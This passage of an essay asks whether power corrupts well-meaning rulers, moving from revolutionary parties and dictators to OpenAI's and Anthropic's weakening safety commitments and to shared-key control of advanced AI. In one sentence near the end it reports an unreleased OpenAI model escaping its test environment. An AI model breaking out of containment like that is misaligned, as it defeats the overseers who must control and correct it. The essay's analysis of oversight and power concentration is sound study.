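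Mugabe began by offering reconciliation to the white minority and expanding schools and clinics. But by 1983, less than three years after independence, his soldiers were killing civilians in Matabeleland, and thousands died. That looks more like a release effect, or a struggle against a rival party, than the usual story of a good man slowly ruined by decades in power. Museveni fits that story better. In 1986 he blamed Africa's problems on leaders who stayed too long, then stayed in power for decades himself. Both men came to power through armed struggle, which may have shaped how they ruled as much as their characters did.

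Five cases could support almost any theory, because people remember the leaders who fit it. Many rulers may have meant to retire but died or lost power first, and nobody counts them. Reputations also depend on when a career ends. If Mugabe had died in 1982, people might now mention him alongside Mandela. A fair test would list every ruler who could have stayed in power, record what each had promised at the start, and count how many left.

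Such a list might still be weak evidence about AI. Leaders have usually given up power where other people could have punished them for keeping it and where someone else was ready to take over. A person with a decisive advantage from AI would not face that threat. He might also believe, perhaps correctly, that any successor would be worse.

### Who comes next

Even a ruler who governs well has to leave power to someone. The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, who reigned from 161 to 180, is the classic example of a philosopher-king. In private notes now known as the *Meditations*, he reminded himself to be just and not to let power change him. His son Commodus succeeded him, executed many senators, left much of the government to favourites and fought as a gladiator. Conspirators had Commodus strangled in 192, and a civil war soon followed.

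None of the four emperors before Marcus was his predecessor's biological son, and three came to power because the previous emperor had adopted them. The emperors who adopted their heirs had no surviving sons, so they never had to choose between a capable stranger and their own child, though admirers have treated adoption as a wise system that Marcus abandoned. Passing over his son Commodus would also have been dangerous, because discontented generals could have supported him as a rival. Marcus may have been a good man who saw no safe alternative to making Commodus his heir.

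Hereditary monarchies had the same problem. Ottinger and Voigtländer cite research suggesting that kings and nobles favoured inheritance by the eldest son because it kept the state stable. That rule did nothing to make the heir capable. Woods rated about 38% of the rulers he studied as clearly incapable. If each ruler's ability were independent of the last one's, the chance that at least one of three successive rulers was clearly incapable would be about 76%. Even if every ruler had a 90% chance of choosing a good successor, the chance of ten good choices in a row would be only 35%.

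A ruler's death can also be an opportunity for his subjects. Jones and Olken studied assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. According to Kellogg School of Management (2008), they found that killing an autocrat led, on average, to lasting moves towards democracy. Death has ended even the most secure reigns, and the most optimistic view of a benevolent dictator tends to ignore what happens after he dies. If AI let a ruler live indefinitely, or kept enforcing his wishes after his death, his country would avoid the risk of a bad successor like Commodus but would lose its best chance of correcting the ruler's mistakes.

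Botswana handled succession better than Rome did. Khama died in office in 1980, and his vice-president, Quett Masire, took over as the constitution required. Masire served until he retired in 1998, and he comes tenth in Easterly and Pennings's ranking. Botswana may have been lucky to get two good leaders in a row, but if Masire had governed badly, voters could have removed him at the next election.

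## Revolutionary parties after victory

Revolutionary parties often promised to give up power, which few monarchs or dictators ever did. They said they had to control the state for a while to free everyone else, and many of their members had risked prison or death for that. They are the closest historical match to a group that wants a decisive advantage in AI for humanity's benefit, such as a company that believes it must win the race to keep the technology out of worse hands. Some critics predicted how these parties would behave long before any of them governed.

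### What the critics predicted

The Russian anarchist Bakunin, in *Statism and Anarchy* (1873), attacked Karl Marx's plan for workers to take over the state. He argued that forty million Germans could not all sit in the government, so a few would rule the rest. Even if those few had once been workers, he wrote, they "will cease to be workers" and will look down on those who still are. Marxists answered that the dictatorship would be temporary, but Bakunin replied that every dictatorship aims to perpetuate itself.

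*Conspectus of Bakunin's Statism and Anarchy* (Marx, 1926) is Marx's line-by-line reply to Bakunin, written as private notes in 1874 and 1875 and published long after Marx's death. Marx wrote that a worker who governs is still a worker, just as a factory owner who joins the town council is still a capitalist. The comparison is weak, because the councillor still owns his factory, while the worker has left his workshop and lives on a state salary. Marx also compared workers in government to the managers of workers' cooperatives, but a cooperative's members can dismiss a bad manager or leave. He expected the workers' rule over other classes to end once they had removed the economic basis of class, but he did not explain who, apart from the rulers, would decide when that had happened.

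Robert Michels found a similar pattern in a party that had not yet won power, the German Social Democrats, to which he belonged from 1902 to 1907. *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, sums up his "iron law" as "Who says organization, says oligarchy." Thousands of members cannot meet and debate every decision, so they choose delegates. As the work becomes more complicated, the delegates become full-time experts whom ordinary members can neither check nor easily replace. Leaders can then get their way by threatening to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 Italian socialist deputies did resign, in a dispute with their own members over a general strike, and all but three won their seats back. Leaders also control the party's newspapers, arrange for one another to attend its congresses, and after enough years treat the job as their property.

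Michels thought that leaders change psychologically, but he put more weight on how indispensable they become, which is an effect of their situation. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts that there is at least a tendency of this kind, and that workers who become professional politicians typically stop being working class. But "iron law" is too strong. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an American printers' union in which two organised parties regularly voted each other out of office. Social Democrats who disliked their leaders could also join another party, which citizens of a one-party state cannot do.

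The Marxist revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg wrote *The Russian Revolution* in a German prison in 1918, when the Bolsheviks had held power for less than a year. She supported their revolution but argued that nobody had a recipe for building a socialist society, so the new rulers needed open criticism to discover their mistakes. "Freedom is always and exclusively freedom for the one who thinks differently," she wrote. She predicted that without elections and a free press, the soviets (elected councils of workers, soldiers and peasants) would become lifeless. A few dozen party leaders would rule, occasionally inviting selected workers to meetings to applaud them.

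Luxemburg accepted the use of force against the old ruling class, and thought it unreasonable to expect a model democracy from a country at war and partly under German occupation. She thought the danger began when the Bolsheviks chose to "make a virtue of necessity" and turn emergency measures into a theory. When revolution reached Germany that November, she herself opposed electing a national assembly and wanted workers' councils to take power. Right-wing soldiers murdered her two months later, so nobody knows how she would have governed.

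### The Bolsheviks from 1917 to 1921

The Bolsheviks may have been acting on beliefs they already held, or responding to a civil war. Power may also have changed them, or harsher people may have pushed out milder ones. The order of events helps distinguish these explanations.

The Bolsheviks seized power in Petrograd, then the capital, on 7 November 1917. They had denounced the previous government for delaying elections to a Constituent Assembly, which was to decide how Russia would be governed. Two days later, they gave themselves the power to close hostile newspapers. They promised to lift the restrictions once normal conditions returned, but never lifted them. Several leading Bolsheviks, including Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, resigned their posts that month because they wanted a coalition with other socialists. Some of them warned that a purely Bolshevik government could survive only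 through political terror.

Zinoviev reconciled with the party within days, and in 1921 he imposed martial law on Petrograd when its workers went on strike. He is one of the better examples of a Bolshevik who behaved differently after gaining power, although he may have given in to his colleagues without changing his mind.

**The Cheka.** In December 1917 the government created a political police force, the Cheka, to fight counter-revolution and sabotage. The sabotage included a middle-class boycott that, as Luxemburg noted, had crippled the railways, the post, the schools and the administration for months. The Cheka's first penalties included confiscating property and ration cards, but by late February 1918, with German troops advancing, it could shoot suspects without trial. On one day that August, an assassin killed the head of the Petrograd Cheka and another attacker wounded Lenin. The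 government proclaimed a "Red Terror", and the Cheka shot hundreds of hostages within days. Estimates of how many people it executed during the civil war range from about 13,000, a figure from one of its senior officials, to well over 100,000.

War probably explains much of the scale of the killing, but Lenin had been willing to kill opponents earlier. Leon Trotsky, his closest colleague in the takeover, later recalled that Lenin was indignant when the new government repealed the death penalty for soldiers in its first days, and asked how anyone could make a revolution without firing squads.

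**The Constituent Assembly.** The elections went ahead in late November. The Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the votes, while the Socialist Revolutionaries, supported mainly by peasants, won about 40%. In *On the Opening of the Constituent Assembly*, Lenin called rumours that the assembly would never meet "absolutely false". It met on 18 January 1918 and refused to recognise the Soviet government. The Bolshevik deputies walked out, and so did their allies, the Left Socialist Revolutionaries. In *Instruction, Night of January 18, 1918*, Lenin (1918) ordered the guards to let the remaining deputies leave the palace and then admit nobody without special orders.

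In his draft decree closing the Constituent Assembly, Lenin (1918) argued that what was left of it could only be "a screen" for people trying to overthrow Soviet power. The soviets' executive committee approved the closure with two votes against and five abstentions. According to *Newspapers on the Constituent Assembly* (1918), Lenin defended the closure in a two-hour speech, to applause from most of the hall and cries of "Dictator".

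Trotsky gave a more specific reason for dissolving the Constituent Assembly. The Socialist Revolutionaries had split after drawing up their lists of candidates, so peasants who supported the party's left wing had unknowingly voted for its right wing. That was a fair complaint, but as Luxemburg pointed out, it was an argument for a new election, which the Bolsheviks never held. In a passage republished by Workers' Liberty, Trotsky also argued from principle that Marxists had "never been worshippers of formal democracy".

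The civil war cannot easily explain the closure of the Constituent Assembly, because large-scale fighting began only in the middle of 1918. The closure also helped cause the war, since Socialist Revolutionary deputies set up a rival government on the Volga that June in the assembly's name. Political conviction is a better explanation. At a party congress in 1903, the Marxist leader Georgi Plekhanov had said that if the people elected a bad parliament, revolutionaries should try to dissolve it within two weeks. Lenin had rejected a parliamentary republic in April 1917, six months before he took power, because he considered the soviets a higher form of democracy.

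The Bolsheviks were soon overriding voters even in the soviets, their own preferred system of government. The historian Vladimir Brovkin found that their socialist rivals won soviet elections in many provincial capitals in the spring of 1918, and that the Bolsheviks often responded by disbanding the soviets they had lost. In June they expelled the main rival parties from the national executive committee.

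By November 1920 the Bolsheviks had defeated the last large army of the Whites, their main opponents in the civil war. If the war had been the main reason for repression, they should have eased the repression after winning. They relaxed economic controls, letting peasants sell surplus grain from the spring of 1921, but tightened political controls. This does not prove that the war was a minor reason, because the Bolsheviks still faced collapsed industry, approaching famine and peasant revolts.

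In March 1921 sailors at the Kronstadt naval base, who had been among the Bolsheviks' most important supporters in 1917, demanded new elections to the soviets by secret ballot and free speech for workers, peasants and left-wing parties. The government called the revolt a White plot. It also feared that foreign ships could reach the rebels once the ice around the island melted. The Red Army stormed the base, and Soviet courts sentenced more than 2,000 people to death. Lenin conceded at the party congress that the sailors wanted neither the Whites nor the Bolsheviks. Paul Avrich, in his history *Kronstadt 1921* (1970), sympathised with the rebels but thought the Bolsheviks were justified in subduing them, because the revolt could have let the Whites return.

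**The ban on factions.** During the fighting at Kronstadt, the same congress ordered all organised groups within the party to dissolve. Lenin argued that enemies would exploit any split. A secret clause allowed the Central Committee to expel its own members by a two-thirds vote. Karl Radek, a committee member who later died in one of Stalin's prison camps, told the congress that he felt the rule might one day be used against people like himself, but that he would vote for it anyway.

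In 1904, as an opponent of Lenin, Trotsky predicted that the party's organisation would replace the party, the Central Committee would replace the organisation, and finally a dictator would replace the Central Committee. But in 1921 he supported the party's ban on factions.

There is little sign that power made Lenin greedy, or that he came to want things he would have condemned in 1917. Conviction explains the early steps, war much of the terror's scale, and fear of losing power the choices of 1921. That fear was reasonable, since the Whites would have shot many of the leaders. A reader of *Why Does Power Corrupt?* comments that some revolutionaries never betray their ideals because the ideals were harmful to begin with. Another comment proposes a selection effect, in which an ideology that permits any means for the sake of a distant future helps its followers win power, so the movements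 that win are more likely to hold such an ideology.

### Stalin's rise

Joseph Stalin became the party's general secretary in 1922, which gave him great influence over appointments. Within a year Lenin, by then seriously ill, had dictated a note recommending his removal because he was too rude for the post. The other leaders kept him, partly because Zinoviev and Kamenev were more afraid of Trotsky. Stalin joined them against Trotsky, then joined Nikolai Bukharin against them, and finally turned on Bukharin. Each time he could accuse the losers of forming a faction. By 1929 he had no serious rival. He had all four men killed by 1940.

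A moderate advantage in each contest can become a large one over a series of contests. Suppose eight leaders, one of them ruthless, compete in three knock-out rounds. The ruthless one wins all three 12.5% of the time if ruthlessness makes no difference, and 51% of the time if it raises his chance of winning each round from 50% to 80%.

Stalin's rivals had also supported violent repression, however. Trotsky had demanded Kronstadt's surrender and backed the assault, and Zinoviev had run Petrograd during the Red Terror. Stalin also won because he was a capable organiser whom the others underestimated. But by banning factions and shutting out other parties, his rivals had removed the people who might have protected them. In his 1956 speech denouncing Stalin, Nikita Khrushchev said that the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidate members elected to the Central Committee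 at the 1934 party congress.

### Other victorious revolutionaries

In 1957, the Chinese Communist Party branded about half a million people "rightists" after Mao invited criticism of the party, and many lost their jobs or went to labour camps. In Cuba, Fidel Castro promised elections in 1959 but kept postponing them, and he ruled until illness made him step aside in 2006. Both governments faced real foreign threats, including an American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, so, as in Russia, it is hard to tell how much they acted from conviction and how much in response to danger.

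Nicaragua is more informative because the same man gained power twice. Daniel Ortega's Sandinistas overthrew the Somoza dictatorship in 1979. In 1990 they lost an election and he handed over the presidency. He had strong reasons to, because the country was exhausted by a war against American-backed rebels and foreign observers had monitored the vote. He won the presidency back in 2006, and his allies in the courts and the legislature then removed the limits on his re-election. More than 300 people died when his government crushed protests in 2018. Before the 2021 election it jailed his main challengers and several old comrades. One of these comrades, Hugo Torres, who had taken part in the 1974 raid that freed Ortega from Somoza's prison, died in custody.

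Decades of politics may have changed Ortega, or he may already have wanted to stay in office in 1990, when checks on his power restrained him. His party's membership also changed, as many Sandinistas who wanted a more democratic party had left by the mid-1990s.

José Figueres of Costa Rica, by contrast, gave up power after winning a short civil war in 1948. The war followed the government's attempt to annul an election that Otilio Ulate had won. Figueres agreed with Ulate to govern for 18 months and then hand over power. In office he abolished the army, but he also outlawed the Communist Party. His own party won only four of the 45 seats in a constituent assembly, which rejected his draft constitution. Figueres accepted the result, although he had the guns, and gave Ulate the presidency in November 1949. Voters later elected Figueres president twice.

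Figueres's character may have mattered, but Ulate had far more popular support than he did, and Costa Ricans were used to contested elections. The American revolutionaries also had to share power, because no single party controlled the army and all thirteen state legislatures. Several states still confiscated the property of people loyal to Britain, and in 1798 Congress made it a crime to publish "false, scandalous and malicious" attacks on the government. But the Federalists, who had passed that law, left office after losing the election of 1800.

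### What happens across many revolutions

Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way's *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) compares autocracies born of violent social revolution since 1900 with other autocracies. About 71% of the revolutionary ones lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19% of the others. Levitsky and Way attribute the gap to the conflicts that radical policies provoke after victory. Civil war or foreign attack destroys some of the new regimes, but leaves the survivors with a united leadership, a loyal army and police, and no independent groups strong enough to resist.

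On this account, the Bolshevik party's convictions helped provoke the war that it then used to justify repression, so war and conviction are not separate explanations of its rule. A leading AI actor could similarly create its own emergency by alarming its rivals.

Levitsky and Way's figures don't measure how often revolutionaries become dictators, because the sample contains only revolutions that produced autocracies, which excludes Costa Rica's. The comparison could also overstate the effect of fighting, since movements that were already disciplined are more likely both to win a revolution and to survive afterwards.

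In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. A country had a 57% chance of being a democracy five years after a successful nonviolent campaign, compared with less than 6% after a successful violent one. They argue that nonviolent campaigns need far more participants, who expect a say afterwards, while a small armed group can win with secrecy and strict command.

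But people are more likely to take up arms against a government that shoots peaceful protesters, and countries with such governments may have poor prospects for democracy whoever wins. Chenoweth and Stephan adjusted for how democratic each country already was, but no adjustment can capture everything that makes a movement turn violent. Mass participation also does not guarantee a good result. Chenoweth and Stephan count the Iranian revolution of 1979 as a nonviolent success, but it brought a clerical dictatorship to power.

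If this explanation is right, winning without many supporters is a bad sign even when the winners mean well. A group that gained control through AI might need fewer supporters than any armed movement.

### Yudkowsky on seizing power for the common good

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that evolution made people sincere before they gain power and exploitative afterwards. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he described humans as running on "corrupted hardware". If people evolved to believe that their own rise is good for everyone, that belief is weak evidence that their rise is actually good. He therefore proposed a rule that people should not cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would benefit the tribe.

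An example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Let b be the share of opportunities to seize power in which doing so really would help everyone, t the chance that a person recognises such a case, and f the chance that she wrongly sees one where it doesn't exist. Then

chance that she is right = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

If b is 1%, t is 90% and f is 10%, she is right about 8% of the time. Seizing power would then break even only if a justified seizure did eleven times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. Cutting f to 1% would make her right 48% of the time.

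People who know about the bias may still fail to correct for it when they redo the calculation, because the bias can affect that reasoning too. As Yudkowsky asked in *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?" They may also decide, because of the bias, that the warning applies mainly to others. Trotsky understood in 1904 how a party could end up under a dictator, but he still supported the ban on factions. Yudkowsky adds that some kinds of action occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered, so even an honest calculation can leave out the worst outcome.

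The harder objection is that such a rule would also forbid justified action. Yudkowsky discusses the Norwegian saboteurs who sank a ferry in 1944 to keep heavy water from Nazi Germany's nuclear programme. They did not warn a watchman who had helped them, and 18 people died. He could not bring himself to condemn them, and *Ethical Injunctions* ends without endorsing rules that hold in every possible situation. One reader of *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* asked what happens when an enormous number of lives is at stake. Another replied that this makes it even more important not to rely on a judgement that may be corrupted. But by that reasoning, someone should do nothing while a worse group takes over, which can also be a catastrophic mistake.

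Yudkowsky's rule also depends on the evidence that people reason badly about power. He refers to "historical statistics" but does not give any. Chenoweth and Stephan found that few violent victories led to democracy, which offers some support, but their figures cannot show how many of the victors sincerely believed they were acting for everyone. Yudkowsky exempts a well-designed AI from the rule because he considers corruption by power a human adaptation. Some readers objected that competition could reward the same behaviour in AI systems. Even if Yudkowsky is right, the exemption would not cover a person who gives orders to an obedient AI.

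As Yudkowsky words it, the rule forbids only cheating to seize power, so it does not rule out resisting a tyrant or stopping someone else from seizing control. A strict version would probably condemn Figueres, who took up arms and ruled for 18 months without an election. But he had agreed with Ulate beforehand on when he would leave and who would replace him, whereas the Bolsheviks kept the power to decide when their emergency was over.

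## How AI companies' founding promises have held up

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared what someone might do with advanced AI, and decided to build it themselves under promises about how they would behave. Neither company has unchecked power, because rivals, courts, staff, investors and governments can still constrain it. But both have gained a great deal of power in a few years, so their record gives some early evidence of what happens to good intentions as people gain power. The evidence is weak because two companies are a tiny sample, and because much of the pressure on them has come from competition, which would ease for a company with a decisive advantage.

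### OpenAI's founders on one another

In May 2015 Sam Altman told the entrepreneur Elon Musk in an email that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails from Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts. That December, Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory.

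According to OpenAI's own timeline, its researchers realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars' worth of computing power to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most tasks). The founders discussed adding a for-profit company and argued about who would control it. On 20 September 2017 two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Elon Musk that the terms under discussion could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want that, but according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, they wrote that his conduct in the negotiation suggested otherwise. They also reminded him that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", in a passage quoted in Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good*.

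They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and complained that his reasons kept changing. Musk called the email "the final straw", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Musk had worried for years that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, might create an AGI dictatorship.

Each founder could see the danger of somebody else having control. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. This was their best argument, and it did not depend on Musk being a bad man. But they were also bargaining over their own share of control, and talk of dictatorship was useful for that.

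### What became of the nonprofit

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. That year OpenAI published a charter promising that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. OpenAI would judge whether a rival qualified. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money.

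On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board used its authority to dismiss Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and within five days the board agreed to take him back. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, signed the employees' letter. Most of the directors who had removed Altman then left the board.

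The head of an AI company depends on researchers who can leave, which ought to restrain him, but in Altman's case this dependence protected him from the board that was supposed to restrain him. Selectorate theory offers one reason, since the employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion and would have lost a fortune if the company had collapsed. They may also have sincerely thought the board was wrong. It had explained very little, and a law firm later concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but that power had little effect once the staff refused to accept its decision.

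In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The plan would have taken away the nonprofit's control, but OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. The restructuring of October 2025 gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. It also ended the caps on investors' profits.

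Some of these changes look less like corruption because the founders first thought of them before they had much power. They realized in 2017 that a charity could not raise enough money. The retreat from openness began even earlier, in January 2016, when Sutskever wrote to Musk, weeks after the launch, that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI. Musk agreed.

The end of the profit caps is harder to judge. Investors had made some of their funding conditional on the restructuring, so competition for capital explains much of the decision. But many employees owned shares that would be worth more without a cap, so self-interest would have led to the same decision. Nonprofit control survived after discussions with officials who could have gone to court to defend it. Like the conduct of Brazil's first-term mayors, its survival is stronger evidence of the power of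 those officials than of the character of the people they supervised.

Musk sued Altman and OpenAI for $150 billion, accusing them of betraying the original mission. A jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict settled a claim for damages, which a company can defeat without having kept its promises. Musk was also poorly placed to defend the mission, since he had sought control of OpenAI in 2017 and later founded a competitor, xAI.

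### Anthropic's promise to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. They later added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares but can appoint a majority of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the arrangement as weak, opaque and open to investor influence.

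Anthropic's best-known promise was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which it called "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would have to pause. Williams and Freund trace how this commitment changed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second, in October 2024, let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. The third, on 24 February 2026, removed the language that implied a pause.

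Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some future ones, including security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing its models, into recommendations for the whole industry. In return, it promised a Risk Report every three to six months explaining its decisions to go ahead, and a public list of safety goals that it does not consider binding.

The company gave two main reasons. First, if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it could no longer do safety research. Second, the old rules discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

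Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added a third in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic had expected to find a clear line beyond which a model was dangerous. In May 2025 it switched on stronger protections because it could no longer show that the risk of a model helping someone make chemical or biological weapons was low. Nine months later, despite running a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thought that a company that paused alone while the evidence was this unclear would probably seem to be raising a false alarm.

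The timing can be read in two ways. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model had not reached the threshold for automating entry-level research, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Under the old policy, crossing it would have required the company to show how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped both the threshold and the requirement. Anthropic may have changed the rule because it was about to become burdensome. But people also tend to discover a rule's faults when they first have to apply it, and Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year. Anthropic had also just published a report on the risk that its model might sabotage the company's work, which addressed some of the same issues.

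Many readers of Karnofsky's post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, were angry. One replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argued that people who can change a commitment whenever they like haven't committed to anything. Another pointed out that the people revising the policy stood to become very rich. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its promise was binding, but said he had seen few specific examples of people who had relied on it.

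Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but warmed to it, because they prefer honesty to a promise the company would not have kept. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks. Their defence of the new policy is reasonable, but it means accepting that Anthropic would have broken its old promise. Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause because pausing could mean falling behind, which is when such a promise matters most.

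### An accusation and an offer

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include Nobel laureates, safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, as saying they all feared "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

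The statement's charge that Anthropic "quietly weakened" its pledges is one of the weaker ones, because the company announced the February change and Karnofsky defended it at length in public. The Center also says that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, but the company's record is mixed. In 2024 it asked for amendments that softened a Californian bill, SB 1047, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed a milder law, SB 53. Several signatories also work for other AI companies. The central charge does not depend on these points. Anthropic argues that it should stay at the front because worse people would otherwise lead, and revolutionary parties made much the same argument for controlling the state.

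On 30 November, Altman and Brockman made their own offer in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the two want to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

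OpenAI has already made some sacrifices. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. Altman and Brockman describe a pause in September that they say came "at a real competitive cost". Pausing counts in the company's favour, although a developer that has just lost control of a model also has selfish reasons to stop.

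By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both said that they would accept stricter limits if their competitors did. Such an offer requires almost nothing of a company until its competitors agree, so a cynical company would make it as readily as a sincere one.

### Corruption, competition or a change of mind

Other developers loosened their promises in the same period. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. When companies with very different leaders change in the same direction together, a shared cause such as competition or politics is more likely than the moral decline of one person. Corruption can't be ruled out, because all these companies were also becoming richer and more powerful. But Anthropic kept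 some limits on military use. In early 2026 it refused the American government's demand to drop them, and lost government business as a result.

Competition can also lead companies to loosen their commitments repeatedly. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and the faster pace pushes companies to loosen them further. If companies that keep burdensome promises fall behind their competitors, the leader will be one that revised its promises, even if nobody's character changed.

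How the companies respond to future legislation would help to distinguish between the explanations. A company that drops a promise only because of its rivals should want a law that binds them all. Williams and Freund make this point about Anthropic, and think its efforts fall short of what its own reasoning requires. The same test applies to OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but has since called, in *AI policy window*, for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. If either company opposes a bill that contains the limits it has asked for, competition will no longer be a good excuse for dropping its promises.

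According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's policy is to adopt stronger safeguards if others do or if it has a clear lead. If it gains that lead and finds a new reason to wait, self-interest becomes a much better explanation. A company can also reasonably relax a rule when it learns that a risk is smaller than it thought, but it should sometimes learn that a risk is larger and tighten a rule.

A rival's progress might justify breaking a promise to pause, but it can hardly justify silencing critics. OpenAI once pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and according to the critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic put similar terms in some severance agreements. Both companies backed down after public criticism. Two cases of ordinary corporate secrecy don't prove that power corrupted anyone, but the agreements weakened a check on the companies and did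 nothing for safety.

The leaders' sincerity is weak evidence that power hasn't corrupted them. If Yudkowsky is right about corrupted hardware, someone whose judgement has been distorted by power would experience the result as an honest change of mind. That is a reason to have outsiders apply these tests.

### Binding a developer in advance

A well-meaning developer could try to limit what it can do later, for example by sharing control so that nobody can use the most capable systems alone. Suppose five people hold keys, and each has a 20% chance of agreeing to an abusive order and a 90% chance of agreeing to a proper one.

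| Who has to agree | Chance that an abusive order succeeds | Chance that a proper order succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | 90% |
| Any three of the five | 6% | 99% |
| All five | 0.03% | 59% |
| Any three, but all five always think alike | 20% | 90% |

Requiring three of the five key holders to agree is better in both respects than relying on one person, but only if the holders decide independently. If one executive chooses all five holders, or all five own shares whose value depends on the order, the extra keys add little. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the nonprofit and the company it was supposed to control.

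Outside audits are a second method. Pitesa and Thau found that having to justify a procedure restrained people in power, and Anthropic must explain its reasoning in its Risk Reports. But the company sets its own goals and decides what to leave out of the reports. The February policy required an independent reviewer only if a model was extremely capable and Anthropic had removed a significant part of the report. In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The Brazilian audits suggest that such reviews will achieve most if somebody is ready to act on the findings.

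Developers can also publish the rules they train their models to follow, so that outsiders can notice changes to the rules or compare them with what the models do. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Its reasoning resembles Forethought's account of AI-backed coups, and it asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that tyrants have historically needed. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, it says Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the people seeking it act openly.

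If the training works, Claude would refuse an executive who ordered it to rig an election. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models and not some that it trains for specialised uses. It also tells Claude not to resist retraining, even if Claude has stopped cooperating because of serious misconduct at Anthropic. That rule has a good reason, since a model that fought its developers whenever it judged them corrupt would be dangerous if it judged wrongly. However, the rule lets whoever controls the training remove the refusal. A model's refusal is therefore much more useful if changing its training also requires the consent of several independent people and leaves a record that auditors can inspect.

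### When nobody can enforce a promise

A simple model shows how a promise can fail even if nobody's character changes. Let c be what a company would lose by keeping a promise, e the chance that somebody punishes it for breaking the promise, and L what the punishment would cost. A company that cares only about its own interests keeps the promise if

c ≤ e × L

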